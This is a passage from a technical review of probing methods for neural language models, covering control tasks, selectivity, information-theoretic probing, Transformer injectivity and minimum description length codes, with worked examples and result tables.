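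Pimentel and colleagues also argue that the MLP's trouble with names ending in -s, one of Hewitt and Liang's examples, is no reason to prefer a linear probe, because the MLP makes fewer mistakes overall. It does, but the difference is only 0.1 points. They suggest using a more complex probe in response to another example, in which ELMo's second layer does no better than the untrained network. But in Hewitt and Liang's figures, the second layer led the untrained network by 0.3 points with the linear probe and trailed it by 0.1 with the MLP.

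Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the original distinction. They wrote a probe's cross-entropy as

cross-entropy = H(z) − I(z; h) + D

where H(z) is the entropy of the labels, I(z; h) is the mutual information between label and representation, and D is the number of bits the probe wastes because its probabilities aren't the best possible ones. A low cross-entropy can come from an informative representation (high I) or from a probe that fits the task well (low D), and these are the two explanations that Hewitt and Liang wanted to separate.

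This shows that the question makes sense, but it doesn't support the strongest version of the worry. D is never negative, so no probe can make up for information that the representation lacks. But a powerful probe can compute a property from other information in the representation, as it could from the text itself. Pimentel and colleagues ask whether a property is decodable, while Hewitt and Liang come closer to asking whether it is easy to extract. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this second question and say that it deserves a proper definition. *Pareto Probing* (2020), a follow-up led by Pimentel, scores probes on both accuracy and complexity, and description length measures both in bits.

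Zhu and Rudzicz also argued that control tasks are nearly equivalent to Pimentel and colleagues' control function, which keeps the labels but removes context from the representation. The evidence for this looks weak, although Belinkov repeats the conclusion in his review. The derivation assumes that control labels are independent of the representation. Hewitt and Liang's labels are not, because each word determines its label and the representation usually identifies the word. Zhu and Rudzicz also ran an experiment in which they ranked probes with more than 10,000 different settings by both criteria. The rank correlations were between 0.09 and 0.16 in English, French and Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. They describe this agreement as high because the correlations were just as low between accuracy and cross-entropy rankings for the same criterion. That could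 equally mean that all of these rankings are noisy.

Barez and colleagues (2026) still present selectivity as a check on probe accuracy, and say that a high value indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That claim is too strong, because high selectivity only makes it unlikely that the probe memorised a label for each word. The probe could instead be relying on information about neighbouring words, or on any other correlate of the property that varies with context.

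### When nothing repeats

A control task works for single words because the same words appear in both the training and test sets. A probe can memorise the label for *guard* in training and use it in the test. Belinkov points out that it is less clear how to apply the idea to properties of whole sentences. If each sentence had its own random label, almost no test sentence would have appeared in training, so memorising labels would not help and the ceiling on accuracy would drop to chance.

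In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained probes to predict from the representations of two country names whether the countries share a border. As a control, they shuffled the answers at random among the examples. The probe on the large version of BERT scored 87.3% on the real answers and 51% on the shuffled ones. Guessing would get about 50%, so the selectivity, which is the difference between the two scores, is nearly the same as accuracy minus chance.

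*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports a similar check on 13 language models, with a probe that sorts cases into three classes. Real labels gave accuracies from 69% to 91%, and shuffled labels gave 33.2% on average. The paper presents the difference as a sign that the probe depends on meaningful labels. The check could expose a fault such as test examples leaking into the training data. But a probe of any size would score about a third on unseen examples with shuffled labels, so the result doesn't show how much of the real task the probe learned by itself.

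Wang and colleagues ran into an odder version of the problem, in which selectivity came out higher than the real score. Some of their probes predicted how common a word or short sequence of words is, and they kept any word or sequence from appearing in both the training and test data. The control probes then did worse than guessing the average, so their scores were negative, and subtracting a negative score from the real one raised the result.

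Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, more sensibly left the control out. Their linear probes predict how many times a given letter occurs in a word, and no test word appears in training. They argue that memorising words and their counts wouldn't help on this test, so the control would have nothing to measure. I agree about whole words, but this doesn't exclude every shortcut. Language models split long words into fragments called tokens, and the probe for whole words reads the vector of a word's last token. Different words can end in the same token, so a probe could still learn which counts usually go with a familiar ending.

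Properties of word pairs fall in between. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) probes for the smallest phrase that contains two given words, and its control task assigns a random label to each pair of word types. There are far more pairs than words, so this control task is harder to memorise than one for single words. Higher selectivity on pairs may therefore reflect only the harder control task.

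### Controls for African languages

The original design is still used for tagging. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a control task for MasakhaPOS, a collection of tagged text in African languages. They assigned each word a random tag, keeping the tag frequencies of the real data, and relabelled the training, validation and test sets with these tags. They trained MLP probes with 50 hidden units on every layer of seven networks, for six languages. For two other tasks, they used untrained networks as the baseline. The first was identifying the topic of a news article, which isn't a property of any single word. The second was finding names, which can span several words, so it isn't obvious how to assign them random labels.

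The table shows the best layer's selectivity for three of the networks. XLM-R-large was trained on text in about 100 languages, AfroXLMR adds training on 17 African languages, and AfriBERTa was trained only on text in 11 African languages. An asterisk marks a language that was not in the network's training data.

| Network | Swahili | Igbo | Hausa | Luganda | isiXhosa | Naija Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
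| XLM-R-large | 19.1 | 3.3* | 14.5 | 20.0* | 38.2 | 19.6* |
| AfroXLMR-large | 21.8 | 7.6 | 16.6 | 27.0* | 42.5 | 22.0 |
| AfriBERTa | 18.8 | −0.8 | 14.8 | 18.9* | 30.9* | 14.6 |

The extra African training raised selectivity in all six languages. Within each language, the networks were tested on the same words, so this is reasonable evidence that the training improved what the probes could read.

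Comparisons between languages are much less safe. AfriBERTa was trained on Igbo but not isiXhosa, yet its selectivity is −0.8 for Igbo and 30.9 for isiXhosa. Aduah and Meyer connect the low Igbo scores with the small amount of text from related languages in the networks' training data. The ceiling on control-task accuracy may matter more. isiXhosa packs many grammatical elements into a single word, so a test set probably contains many word forms that were absent from the probe's training data. The probe has no way to predict the control labels for these words, which lowers control accuracy and raises selectivity, regardless of what the network has learned about isiXhosa.

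### Controls for position

Recent studies often probe for properties that change over the course of a text or computation. Position is the likely shortcut for these probes. A probe may do well by detecting that a vector comes from near the start and predicting whatever is usually true there.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) tests small networks that keep track of a changing state, such as whether a running count is odd or even. As a control, each sequence is given the full series of labels from another sequence. This preserves each label's frequency at each position but breaks the link between labels and input. The control probes scored about 50% on the odd-or-even task and 24% on a task with nested brackets, as position alone would predict. The real probes scored nearly 100% on both, so position can't explain their success.

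Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adapted the control task more closely. They had a language model write out its reasoning before answering, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. They saved the model's representation at each token of this reasoning and copied it into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the representation "recovering" if the second run's answer was correct and "failed" if it wasn't. For each of 25 reasoning tasks, they trained a linear probe to predict the label from the representation and tested it on questions it hadn't trained on.

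Representations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by estimating position. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for this. The origin control gives all representations at the same position one random label, while keeping the overall success rate unchanged. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the representations at each position, so each position keeps its success rate.

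The scores below are averages over the 25 tasks. Each is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen recovering representation above a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against the origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
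| Selectivity against the within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The origin control applies Hewitt and Liang's method to positions instead of words, measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels for them. The within-position control measures how much position helps to predict the actual labels, which is closer to what an experimenter wants to subtract. It also suggests a way to address the complaint about ambiguity, which is to shuffle the real tags among the occurrences of each word. *Record* would still be a noun in some places and a verb in others, and the control probe could learn only how often each word takes each tag.

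Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 of these probes, though sometimes barely. On a task about judging causes, Qwen's probe scored only 0.524, with selectivities of −0.021 against the origin control and 0.042 against the within-position one. The other probes mostly scored far higher than position alone would allow, but they may have used a different shortcut. Some questions are probably easier than others, with more recovering representations throughout the reasoning. A probe could learn to recognize easy questions and do the same with new ones, and both controls would count the benefit as selectivity. Shuffling the labels within each question would show how large that benefit is.

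## Does a representation hold more information than the sentence?

Pimentel and colleagues treat probing as a way to measure information, so they recommend always using the most accurate probe. This view also leads to the awkward theorem that BERT's output contains exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself.

### Measuring information

Mutual information is the number of bits by which a perfect reader's uncertainty about a property falls on seeing a representation:

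I(z; h) = H(z) − H(z | h)

H(z) is the entropy of the property z, and H(z | h) is the average entropy that remains once the reader has the representation h. A perfect reader knows the true probability of every tag given every representation.

In the earlier example, half the words in a text are nouns, a quarter are verbs, an eighth are determiners and an eighth are adjectives, so H(z) is 1.75 bits. If a representation shows only whether a word is a noun, no uncertainty remains about the nouns. Half of the other words are verbs, a quarter are determiners and a quarter are adjectives, which leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty for those words. The average over all words is 0.75 bits, so the mutual information is 1.75 − 0.75 = 1 bit.

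A real probe uses probabilities that are somewhat wrong. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence gives the cost of using probabilities q when the true ones are p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(z) log₂ [p(z) / q(z)]

This is the extra surprise in bits. It is zero if q matches p exactly and positive otherwise. Suppose a probe predicts the nouns perfectly but treats the other three tags as equally likely. Its surprise on words with those tags averages log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, while the minimum is 1.5. These words make up half the total, so the extra 0.08 bits on each adds about 0.04 bits to the average per word.

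The data processing inequality, which came up earlier in connection with ResNet-50, says that no function f can add information about z to a representation:

I(z; f(h)) ≤ I(z; h)

Anyone who has h can compute f(h), so h holds at least as much information as f(h). If f is reversible, they hold the same amount, because h can be recovered from f(h).

### The case for the best-performing probe

A probe's surprise at the right tag splits into two parts:

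−log₂ q(z | h) = −log₂ p(z | h) + log₂ [p(z | h) / q(z | h)]

Averaged over all words, the left side is the probe's cross-entropy. The first term on the right becomes H(z | h), and the second becomes the average KL divergence. Therefore

I(z; h) = H(z) − cross-entropy + average KL ≥ H(z) − cross-entropy

In the example, the probe's cross-entropy is 0.79 bits. An experimenter would report that the representation contains at least 0.96 bits of information about the tags, just under the true value of 1 bit.

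The KL term can't be computed for real text because it depends on the unknown true probabilities. But H(z) and H(z | h) are fixed for a given representation, so a probe with a lower cross-entropy must also have a lower KL divergence. Its estimate of the mutual information is therefore closer to the true value and, apart from sampling error in the test data, can't exceed it. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that deliberately choosing a weak probe means choosing a worse estimate. If an MLP extracts information from ELMo that a linear probe misses, then on this view ELMo contained that information and the linear probe's estimate was too low.

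This argument is sound if mutual information is what the experimenter wants to know.

### The equal-information theorem

The theorem assumes that BERT produces a unique vector for each word in each sentence. For example, the vector for *guard* in "The guard will record the visit" must differ from the vector for *guard* in "The guard will visit the record".

Let s be a sentence and BERT(s) the list of vectors that BERT computes for its words. BERT computes the list from the sentence alone, so by the data processing inequality the list can't contain more information about z than the sentence does. Under the assumption, different sentences always produce different lists, so there is an inverse function, BERT⁻¹, that turns each list back into its sentence. Applying the inverse is also a form of processing, so the recovered sentence can't contain more information than the list. In symbols,

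I(z; s) ≥ I(z; BERT(s)) ≥ I(z; BERT⁻¹(BERT(s))) = I(z; s)

The first and last quantities are the same, so all of them are equal.

If every vector is unique, the vector for *guard* alone identifies the whole sentence and the word's position in it. A perfect probe given only that vector could therefore do as well as a perfect reader of the sentence.

The proof uses no facts about grammar, so it applies to any property of a sentence. It also doesn't require BERT to have learned anything. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that Transformers with random weights almost surely preserve all the information in their input, if rounding is ignored. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish a trained network from an untrained one, as Zhang and Bowman's comparison was meant to do.

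Pimentel and colleagues accept the consequence and call the search for syntax in such vectors "nonsensical" under their own definition, because the answer is known in advance. *Pareto Probing* repeats the point and adds that searching for the best possible performance reveals something about the sentence but nothing about the representation. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) call the result unintuitive and attribute it to the assumption of a perfect reader, one with unlimited data and computation. They point out that such a reader would have no reason to use a pretrained network.

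### Are the vectors really unique?

Pimentel and colleagues call their assumption mild. The possible sentences are countable, meaning that someone could number them one by one, whereas the vectors in a continuous space are uncountable. Even vectors drawn at random from such a space would never coincide. There are therefore enough vectors for every word in every sentence to have its own, but a network could still give every word the same vector, for example by always outputting zeros.

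Five years later, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that standard decoder-only Transformers, the GPT type, which read from left to right, almost surely give different prompts different last vectors. They treated the squared distance between two prompts' last vectors as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so small that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of landing in it. They ruled out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. They also proved that gradient descent can't concentrate a spread-out distribution of weights onto that set, so the vectors almost surely stay distinct after training. In a test with about five billion pairs of real prompts, no pair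 shared a last vector.

For these networks, however, the original assumption is false as stated. A word's vector in a left-to-right model depends only on that word and the words before it. "The guard will record the visit" and "The guard will visit the record" begin with the same three words, so their first three vectors are identical. The theorem still holds for the full list of vectors, and for the last vector alone, but it can fail for the vector of a single word, which is what most probes receive. In "The old man the boats", *man* is a verb, but only the following words show this. A GPT-style network gives *man* the same vector there as in "The old man slept", so the sentence contains information about the tag that the vector lacks. BERT avoids this problem because each word's vector depends on the words on both sides, but the 2025 proof doesn't cover BERT.

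Computers also round numbers, which could give two different prompts the same vector. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, looked for such collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models and found none at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a few, mostly in deeper layers. For the prompts that were hardest to tell apart, each differing token also changed the vector less as prompts grew longer. These smaller differences don't reduce mutual information, because a perfect reader can use any difference, however small, but a trained probe may not be able to use them.

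Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm that recovers the text. For each token in turn, it runs the network on candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed vector. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it reconstructed every token from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Anyone who knows English could then tag the recovered words. But the method needs a copy of the network and the vectors at every position. They leave recovering a prompt efficiently from its last vector alone as an open problem.

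They conclude that probes do not fail because information is missing. That is right for a vector computed from the whole text at full precision. Every property that a reader could work out from the text is decodable from such a vector in the broadest sense, so we learn almost nothing from finding that a property is decodable in that sense.

### What context adds

Since the total doesn't help us judge a representation, Pimentel and colleagues measure how much information is lost when a control function c removes something from it. Their function removes the context by identifying the word from its vector and then looking up a fixed vector for that word, so *record* the noun and *record* the verb end up with the same vector. In practice, the experimenter already knows the word and can go straight to the lookup.

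The gain is the information that c removes:

gain = I(z; h) − I(z; c(h)) = H(z | c(h)) − H(z | h)

This can't be negative, by the data processing inequality. It equals the number of bits that h adds for a perfect reader who already has c(h).

To estimate the gain, they trained one set of probes on vectors from multilingual BERT and another on fastText vectors, which are static and trained separately for each language. The probes were MLPs with varying numbers of layers. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLPs and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data.

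For English parts of speech, the entropy of the tags, H(z), was 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so BERT's vectors contain at least 3.38 bits about the tags. The best probe on fastText left 0.39 bits, so its vectors contain at least 3.22 bits. BERT's estimated gain over fastText is 0.39 − 0.23 = 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of H(z).

The 3.38 and 3.22 are both lower bounds, but the difference between two lower bounds isn't a bound on anything. The exact relation is

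true gain = estimated gain + KL for the BERT probe − KL for the fastText probe

If the BERT probe wastes more bits than the fastText probe, the estimate is too low and can fall below zero. In Basque, the probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with BERT and 0.29 with fastText, for an estimated gain of −0.06 bits (the rounded figures would give −0.07). The true gain is at least zero, so the BERT probe must have wasted at least 0.06 bits more than the fastText probe.

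The table gives the results for all eleven languages, with each gain also expressed as a percentage of H(z). The dependency task is to name the relation between a word and its head.

| Language | Training words (tags) | Bits left, BERT (tags) | Bits left, fastText (tags) | Gain, tags | Gain, dependency labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.13 (3.1%) |
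| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 (0.5%) | 0.17 (4.1%) |
| English | 203,762 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 (4.4%) | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.10 (2.2%) |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 (−0.8%) | 0.36 (8.6%) |
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 (8.8%) | 0.36 (8.7%) |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 (4.4%) | 0.26 (6.5%) |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 (−3.5%) | 0.06 (1.6%) |
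| Telugu | 5,082 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 (−0.1%) | 0.23 (6.2%) |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 (−4.2%) | 0.05 (1.2%) |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 (2.8%) | 0.30 (8.0%) |

On parts of speech, BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative gains to limited training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gain was positive in Marathi, with about 3,000 training words, and negative in Finnish, with more than 160,000. The fastText vectors may have had an advantage because each set was trained for one language, whereas multilingual BERT covers about a hundred.

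A second control function shows how large the estimation errors can be. It gives each word its own arbitrary vector, which the probe adjusts during training. In theory these vectors contain the same information as fastText's, because both only identify the word. Yet in English the probe left 0.64 bits of uncertainty with these vectors and 0.39 with fastText's. The 0.25-bit difference comes entirely from what the probes failed to extract, and it is larger than BERT's gain of 0.16 bits.

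Pimentel and colleagues conclude that words are not very ambiguous and that part-of-speech tagging is therefore a poor test of what a network has learned about syntax. The theorem supports this conclusion. With perfect probes, the gain would equal I(z; s | w), the information that a sentence s adds about the tag z of a word w once w is known. BERT doesn't appear in this formula, so a perfect measurement of the gain would describe the language. The gain can't exceed the uncertainty about the tag that remains once the word is known. They roughly estimate that uncertainty at 0.26 bits in English and 0.06 bits in Finnish, though these estimates are probably too low.

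Dependency labels depend more on context, and BERT's gain was positive in all eleven languages, with a high of 0.55 bits in English. Pimentel and colleagues describe this as at most 12% more information than fastText, which makes the gain sound smaller than it is because the 12% is a share of the total entropy of 4.48 bits. The fastText probe had extracted 3.48 bits, so BERT's probe extracted about 16% more. BERT's probe also removed 55% of the uncertainty that fastText had left and raised accuracy from 78% to 91%. The baseline was also generous, because the treebank identified each word's head and both probes received the head's vector along with the word's. Finding the head is a large part of working out a sentence's grammar.

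### The reply from Zhu and Rudzicz

Zhu and Rudzicz defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction by splitting cross-entropy into H(z) − I(z; h) + D, where D is the average KL divergence, the extra bits due to the probe's imperfect fit. The Basque result illustrates their point. BERT's vectors contain at least as much information as fastText's, yet the fastText probe had the lower cross-entropy, so it must have had a smaller D. Ranking the two representations by cross-entropy would therefore put them in the wrong order for information content.

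The reply is less convincing on how to choose a probe. Zhu and Rudzicz say that choosing by cross-entropy is insufficient because a good probe should minimise D. But for a single representation, H(z) and I(z; h) don't change from probe to probe, so the probe with the lowest cross-entropy also has the lowest D. D also doesn't quite capture Hewitt and Liang's concern, because it doesn't distinguish between a probe that does well because the representation makes the property easy to extract and one that does well because it memorised thousands of words.

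They next argue that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent. To compare them, they measure selectivity in bits, as the cross-entropy on the control task minus the cross-entropy on the real task. Writing D′ for the bits wasted on the control task, they get

selectivity in bits = I(z; h) − (D − D′) + constant

For the control function, with D″ for the bits wasted on the stripped vectors,

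estimated gain = true gain − (D − D″)

In both methods, the error is the number of bits wasted on the real task minus the number wasted on the control. It remains to show that D′ and D″ don't matter. The argument for this, in an appendix, assumes perfect randomisation, so that the control labels are independent of the representation and the stripped vectors are independent of the real tags. All the probe can then learn from either control is how common each label is.

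As the previous section noted, Hewitt and Liang's control labels don't meet this condition. For a single representation, this matters little for the first equation, because it changes only the constant. But it matters for the appendix, where D′ becomes the probe's failure to memorise arbitrary labels and D″ its failure to predict real tags from the word alone. There is no obvious reason for these to be equal. The stripped vectors don't meet the condition either. When Pimentel and colleagues gave each English word a fixed random vector, a probe still predicted 83% of the tags and reduced the uncertainty from 3.61 bits to 0.72.

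Pimentel and colleagues use the gain to measure a representation and look for the best probe on each side of the subtraction, whereas Zhu and Rudzicz use it to rank probes, with the same settings on both sides. With Zhu and Rudzicz's method, a probe can rank higher because it does badly on the stripped vectors, a fault similar to the one Pimentel and colleagues found in selectivity.

### Do the two criteria agree in practice?

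The low rank correlations from the previous section are the same in the preprint and in the version published at the EMNLP conference in November 2020. The first column of figures compares Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, measured in accuracy, with the gain, measured in bits. The other two columns each compare one criterion measured in accuracy with the same criterion measured in bits.

| Language | Selectivity (accuracy) and gain (bits) | Selectivity: accuracy and bits | Gain: accuracy and bits |
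|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| French | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Spanish | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

The published abstract says that the two criteria "highly agree", but with a rank correlation of 0.16, one ranking accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the other. The correlations in the other two columns, which Zhu and Rudzicz use as their standard of comparison, are about as low. Overconfidence may be part of the reason. A probe that gives its wrong answers a probability of 0.999 can have the same accuracy as a less confident probe but a much higher cross-entropy.

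The first column also changes both the type of control and the unit. A cleaner test would correlate selectivity with gain in the same unit, but neither version reports that correlation. The experiment doesn't show that the two criteria choose the same probes.

There is better evidence that the two criteria agree loosely. By both, a little weight decay helped, and smaller probes generally did better than larger ones. But on multilingual BERT, Zhu and Rudzicz got better results with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units than with a linear probe, the simplest kind. They recommend using a control, whichever it is, rather than relying on cross-entropy alone. That advice is sensible for comparing representations, even if the two controls aren't equivalent.

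### Ease of extraction

Causal abstraction, like probing, becomes trivial when the tool that reads the activations has no limits. In this method, researchers propose an algorithm that a network might follow and learn a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. They then change the activations and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under a few assumptions, including that no layer loses information about the input, any algorithm matches any network. In their experiments, flexible maps produced near-perfect matches even in language models with random weights. They add that probing researchers never resolved how to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

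Pimentel and colleagues concede that Hewitt and Liang's work can also be read to mean that BERT may make the syntactic information in a sentence easier to extract, even though it can't add any. They see the negative gains in some languages as a sign of how much this matters, because their best probes couldn't extract all the information that BERT's vectors held. They suggest that a good representation should make it easy for a probe to learn the property.

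They don't define ease of extraction themselves, and they warn that the number of layers in a probe is not an adequate measure of it. An MLP with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is wide enough, so a shallow probe isn't necessarily a simple one. The amount of training data matters as well. To learn tags from a random vector for each word, a probe would need to see every word in the vocabulary, and no dataset is large enough for that in a language that keeps forming new words. They end the paper by advising researchers to work on ease of extraction instead of concentrating on the size of probes or the amount of information in representations.

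## How much effort does it take to read a property out?

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes measuring ease of extraction in bits. The description length is the fewest bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. It includes the bits needed to describe the probe and the bits needed to correct its mistakes. If one probe reaches 97% accuracy with a simple rule and another reaches it by memorising thousands of words, the first has the shorter description length.

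### A sender and a receiver

Suppose a sender has a tagged text and a network's vector for each word in it. A receiver has only the vectors, and the sender wants to transmit the tags. With K possible tags, the sender can always use a uniform code, which takes log₂ K bits per word, or about 5.5 bits for 45 tags.

If both sides had the same trained probe, the sender could save bits by using short codewords for the tags that the probe considers likely. Each tag then takes about as many bits to send as the probe's surprise at it, so the whole text costs

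−Σ log₂ g(zᵢ | hᵢ)

or the probe's cross-entropy times the number of words.

But the receiver doesn't have the probe. The sender trained it on the labels, so it contains information about them that must be counted in the message length. Otherwise, a probe that had memorised every label would bring the length close to zero. Voita and Titov use two codes that account for the probe, one directly and the other indirectly. In practice, the experimenter only computes the lengths and doesn't transmit anything.

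### The variational code

The direct method is to send the probe's weights and then the labels. Writing out every weight to many decimal places would be wasteful, because most weights can vary a good deal without affecting the predictions. The variational code therefore describes the weights θ by a probability distribution β, which is wide where precision doesn't matter. Sender and receiver agree beforehand on a prior distribution α, and the length is

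L(variational) = KL(β ‖ α) − E Σ log₂ g_θ(zᵢ | hᵢ)

The KL divergence is the code length of the weights. The other term is the code length of the labels, averaged over weights drawn from β. Training adjusts β to minimize the sum.

For example, suppose the prior for a weight is uniform between −8 and 8. If the labels narrow the weight down to an interval of width 1, encoding it takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. An interval of width 1/64 takes 10 bits. If any value works equally well, β can stay the same as the prior and the weight takes no bits, so the probe can do without it. Voita and Titov chose a prior that encourages this for whole neurons, so training also prunes the probe.

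### The online code

With the online, or prequential, code, the sender never transmits the probe's weights. Sender and receiver first agree on the probe's design, its random starting weights and its training procedure. The sender transmits a first block of labels with the uniform code. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses it to encode the next block. They repeat this, retraining on all the labels sent so far, until the receiver has every label. The receiver can rebuild each probe because it already has the labels used to train it.

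If the blocks end at labels t₁, t₂ and so on up to n, and gⱼ is the probe trained on the first tⱼ labels, the length is

L(online) = t₁ log₂ K − Σⱼ Σᵢ log₂ gⱼ(zᵢ | hᵢ)

where, for each j, i runs over the labels in the block after tⱼ.

This example uses 1,000 labels with two classes, sent in blocks that end at 100, 400 and 1,000. The table compares a real property with random labels, where each word always gets the same label, as in a control task.

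| Block | Labels | Real: bits per label | Real: total bits | Random: bits per label | Random: total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 101 to 400 | 300 | 0.5 | 150 | 0.95 | 285 |
| 401 to 1,000 | 600 | 0.2 | 120 | 0.8 | 480 |
| All | 1,000 | | 370 | | 865 |

The uniform code would take 1,000 bits. For the real property, training the probe on 100 examples is enough to halve the number of bits needed to encode the next labels. The same amount of training hardly helps with the random labels, because the probe can't predict a word's label until it has been trained on that word.

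Voita and Titov also use the online code to estimate how many bits it takes to describe the probe itself. They take the total code length and subtract the bits the labels would need if the receiver already had the final probe, trained on all the data. Suppose the labels would then need 0.1 bits each in both cases, because the probe trained on random labels has memorised them. The labels account for 100 bits in each case, which leaves 270 bits for the probe that learned the real property and 765 for the one that memorised.

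Treating the difference as the description length of the weights began as an intuition. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that an excess of this kind, known as regret, is an upper bound on a description length for the trained weights, measured relative to the distribution of weights that the training algorithm tends to produce from the same inputs. This result supports the interpretation, but it does not make the difference an exact measure of the probe's size.

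### ELMo's layers, measured in bits

Voita and Titov reused Hewitt and Liang's tagging data and control task. Their probe was an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The first block held 0.1% of the 950,028 training words, and each later block roughly doubled the total sent. Layer 0 is ELMo's context-free word vectors. Code lengths are in thousands of bits (kbits).

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Variational code, real / control | Online code, real / control |
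|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, which has no context, the probe is more accurate on the control task than on the real tags. But the control task's online code is 75% longer, because the probe has to learn each control label separately.

A probe trained on 950,000 labelled words can predict the control labels more accurately from layer 0, so Voita and Titov go too far when they describe accuracy as simply wrong about that layer. The code lengths also measure how much learning it took to reach that accuracy.

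At layer 1, the online codes are about 0.10 bits per word for real tags and 0.54 for control labels. The pruned probes are also smaller for real tags than for control labels. Each variational probe started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and the table shows how many of each were left after training.

| ELMo layer | Real tags | Control labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 406 inputs, 33 and 49 units | 427 inputs, 214 and 137 units |
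| 1 | 664 inputs, 55 and 35 units | 824 inputs, 272 and 260 units |
| 2 | 750 inputs, 75 and 41 units | 815 inputs, 308 and 481 units |

At layer 1, training with the variational code leaves about 40,000 of the probe's roughly two million initial weights for the real tags and 307,000 for the control labels. This method finds a probe size during training, while Hewitt and Liang had to try sizes by hand.

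Both codes are shorter for layer 1 than for layer 2, which bears on the question that Hewitt and Liang had reopened. Accuracy couldn't settle it because the order of the layers depended on the random seed. When Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with five seeds, layer 1 was ahead by 97.48% to 97.31% with one seed, and layer 2 was ahead by 97.48% to 97.38% with another. The code lengths gave the same order every time, with a clear gap. So tags are easier to extract from layer 1, at least for these probes. This doesn't rule out Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that probes on layer 1 rely more on word identity, because using word identity would also shorten the code if it helped predict the tags.

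### How stable are the results?

Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings, with one or two hidden layers and between 50 and 1,000 units in each. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task than on the real tags for all but the two smallest probes. The code for the real tags was shorter in all ten settings.

The real task's online codes varied little across probes, from 163 to 173 kbits at layer 0, 87 to 96 at layer 1, and 107 to 116 at layer 2. The control task's codes varied much more, from 477 to 790 kbits at layer 1, where the smallest probes had the longest codes, presumably because they had too little capacity to fit thousands of arbitrary labels. The ranking of the two tasks is therefore robust, but the size of the gap between them depends on the probe.

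### Trained and random layers

In a second test, Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random matrices and kept the trained word vectors. They compared this network with the trained one on seven tasks. The table shows results on five of them for layer 0, the random layer 1 and the trained layer 1. Semantic roles specify who did what to whom, and coreference means that two expressions refer to the same thing.

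| Task | Accuracy: layer 0 / random / trained | Online code, kbits: layer 0 / random / trained |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 91.3 / 95.7 / 97.8 | 462 / 294 / 192 |
| Phrase types | 75.9 / 77.6 / 86.4 | 1,149 / 1,081 / 570 |
| Dependency labels | 80.9 / 90.3 / 94.0 | 175 / 106 / 74 |
| Semantic roles | 81.1 / 84.4 / 91.9 | 381 / 365 / 212 |
| Coreference | 89.9 / 90.7 / 92.9 | 60 / 65 / 51 |

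Voita and Titov argue that code length separates trained networks from random ones much better than accuracy does. On parts of speech, the accuracies differ by only 2.1 points, while the random layer's code is 53% longer. But part of this contrast comes from reporting accuracy instead of error, since the random layer's error rate is 4.3%, nearly twice the trained layer's 2.2%.

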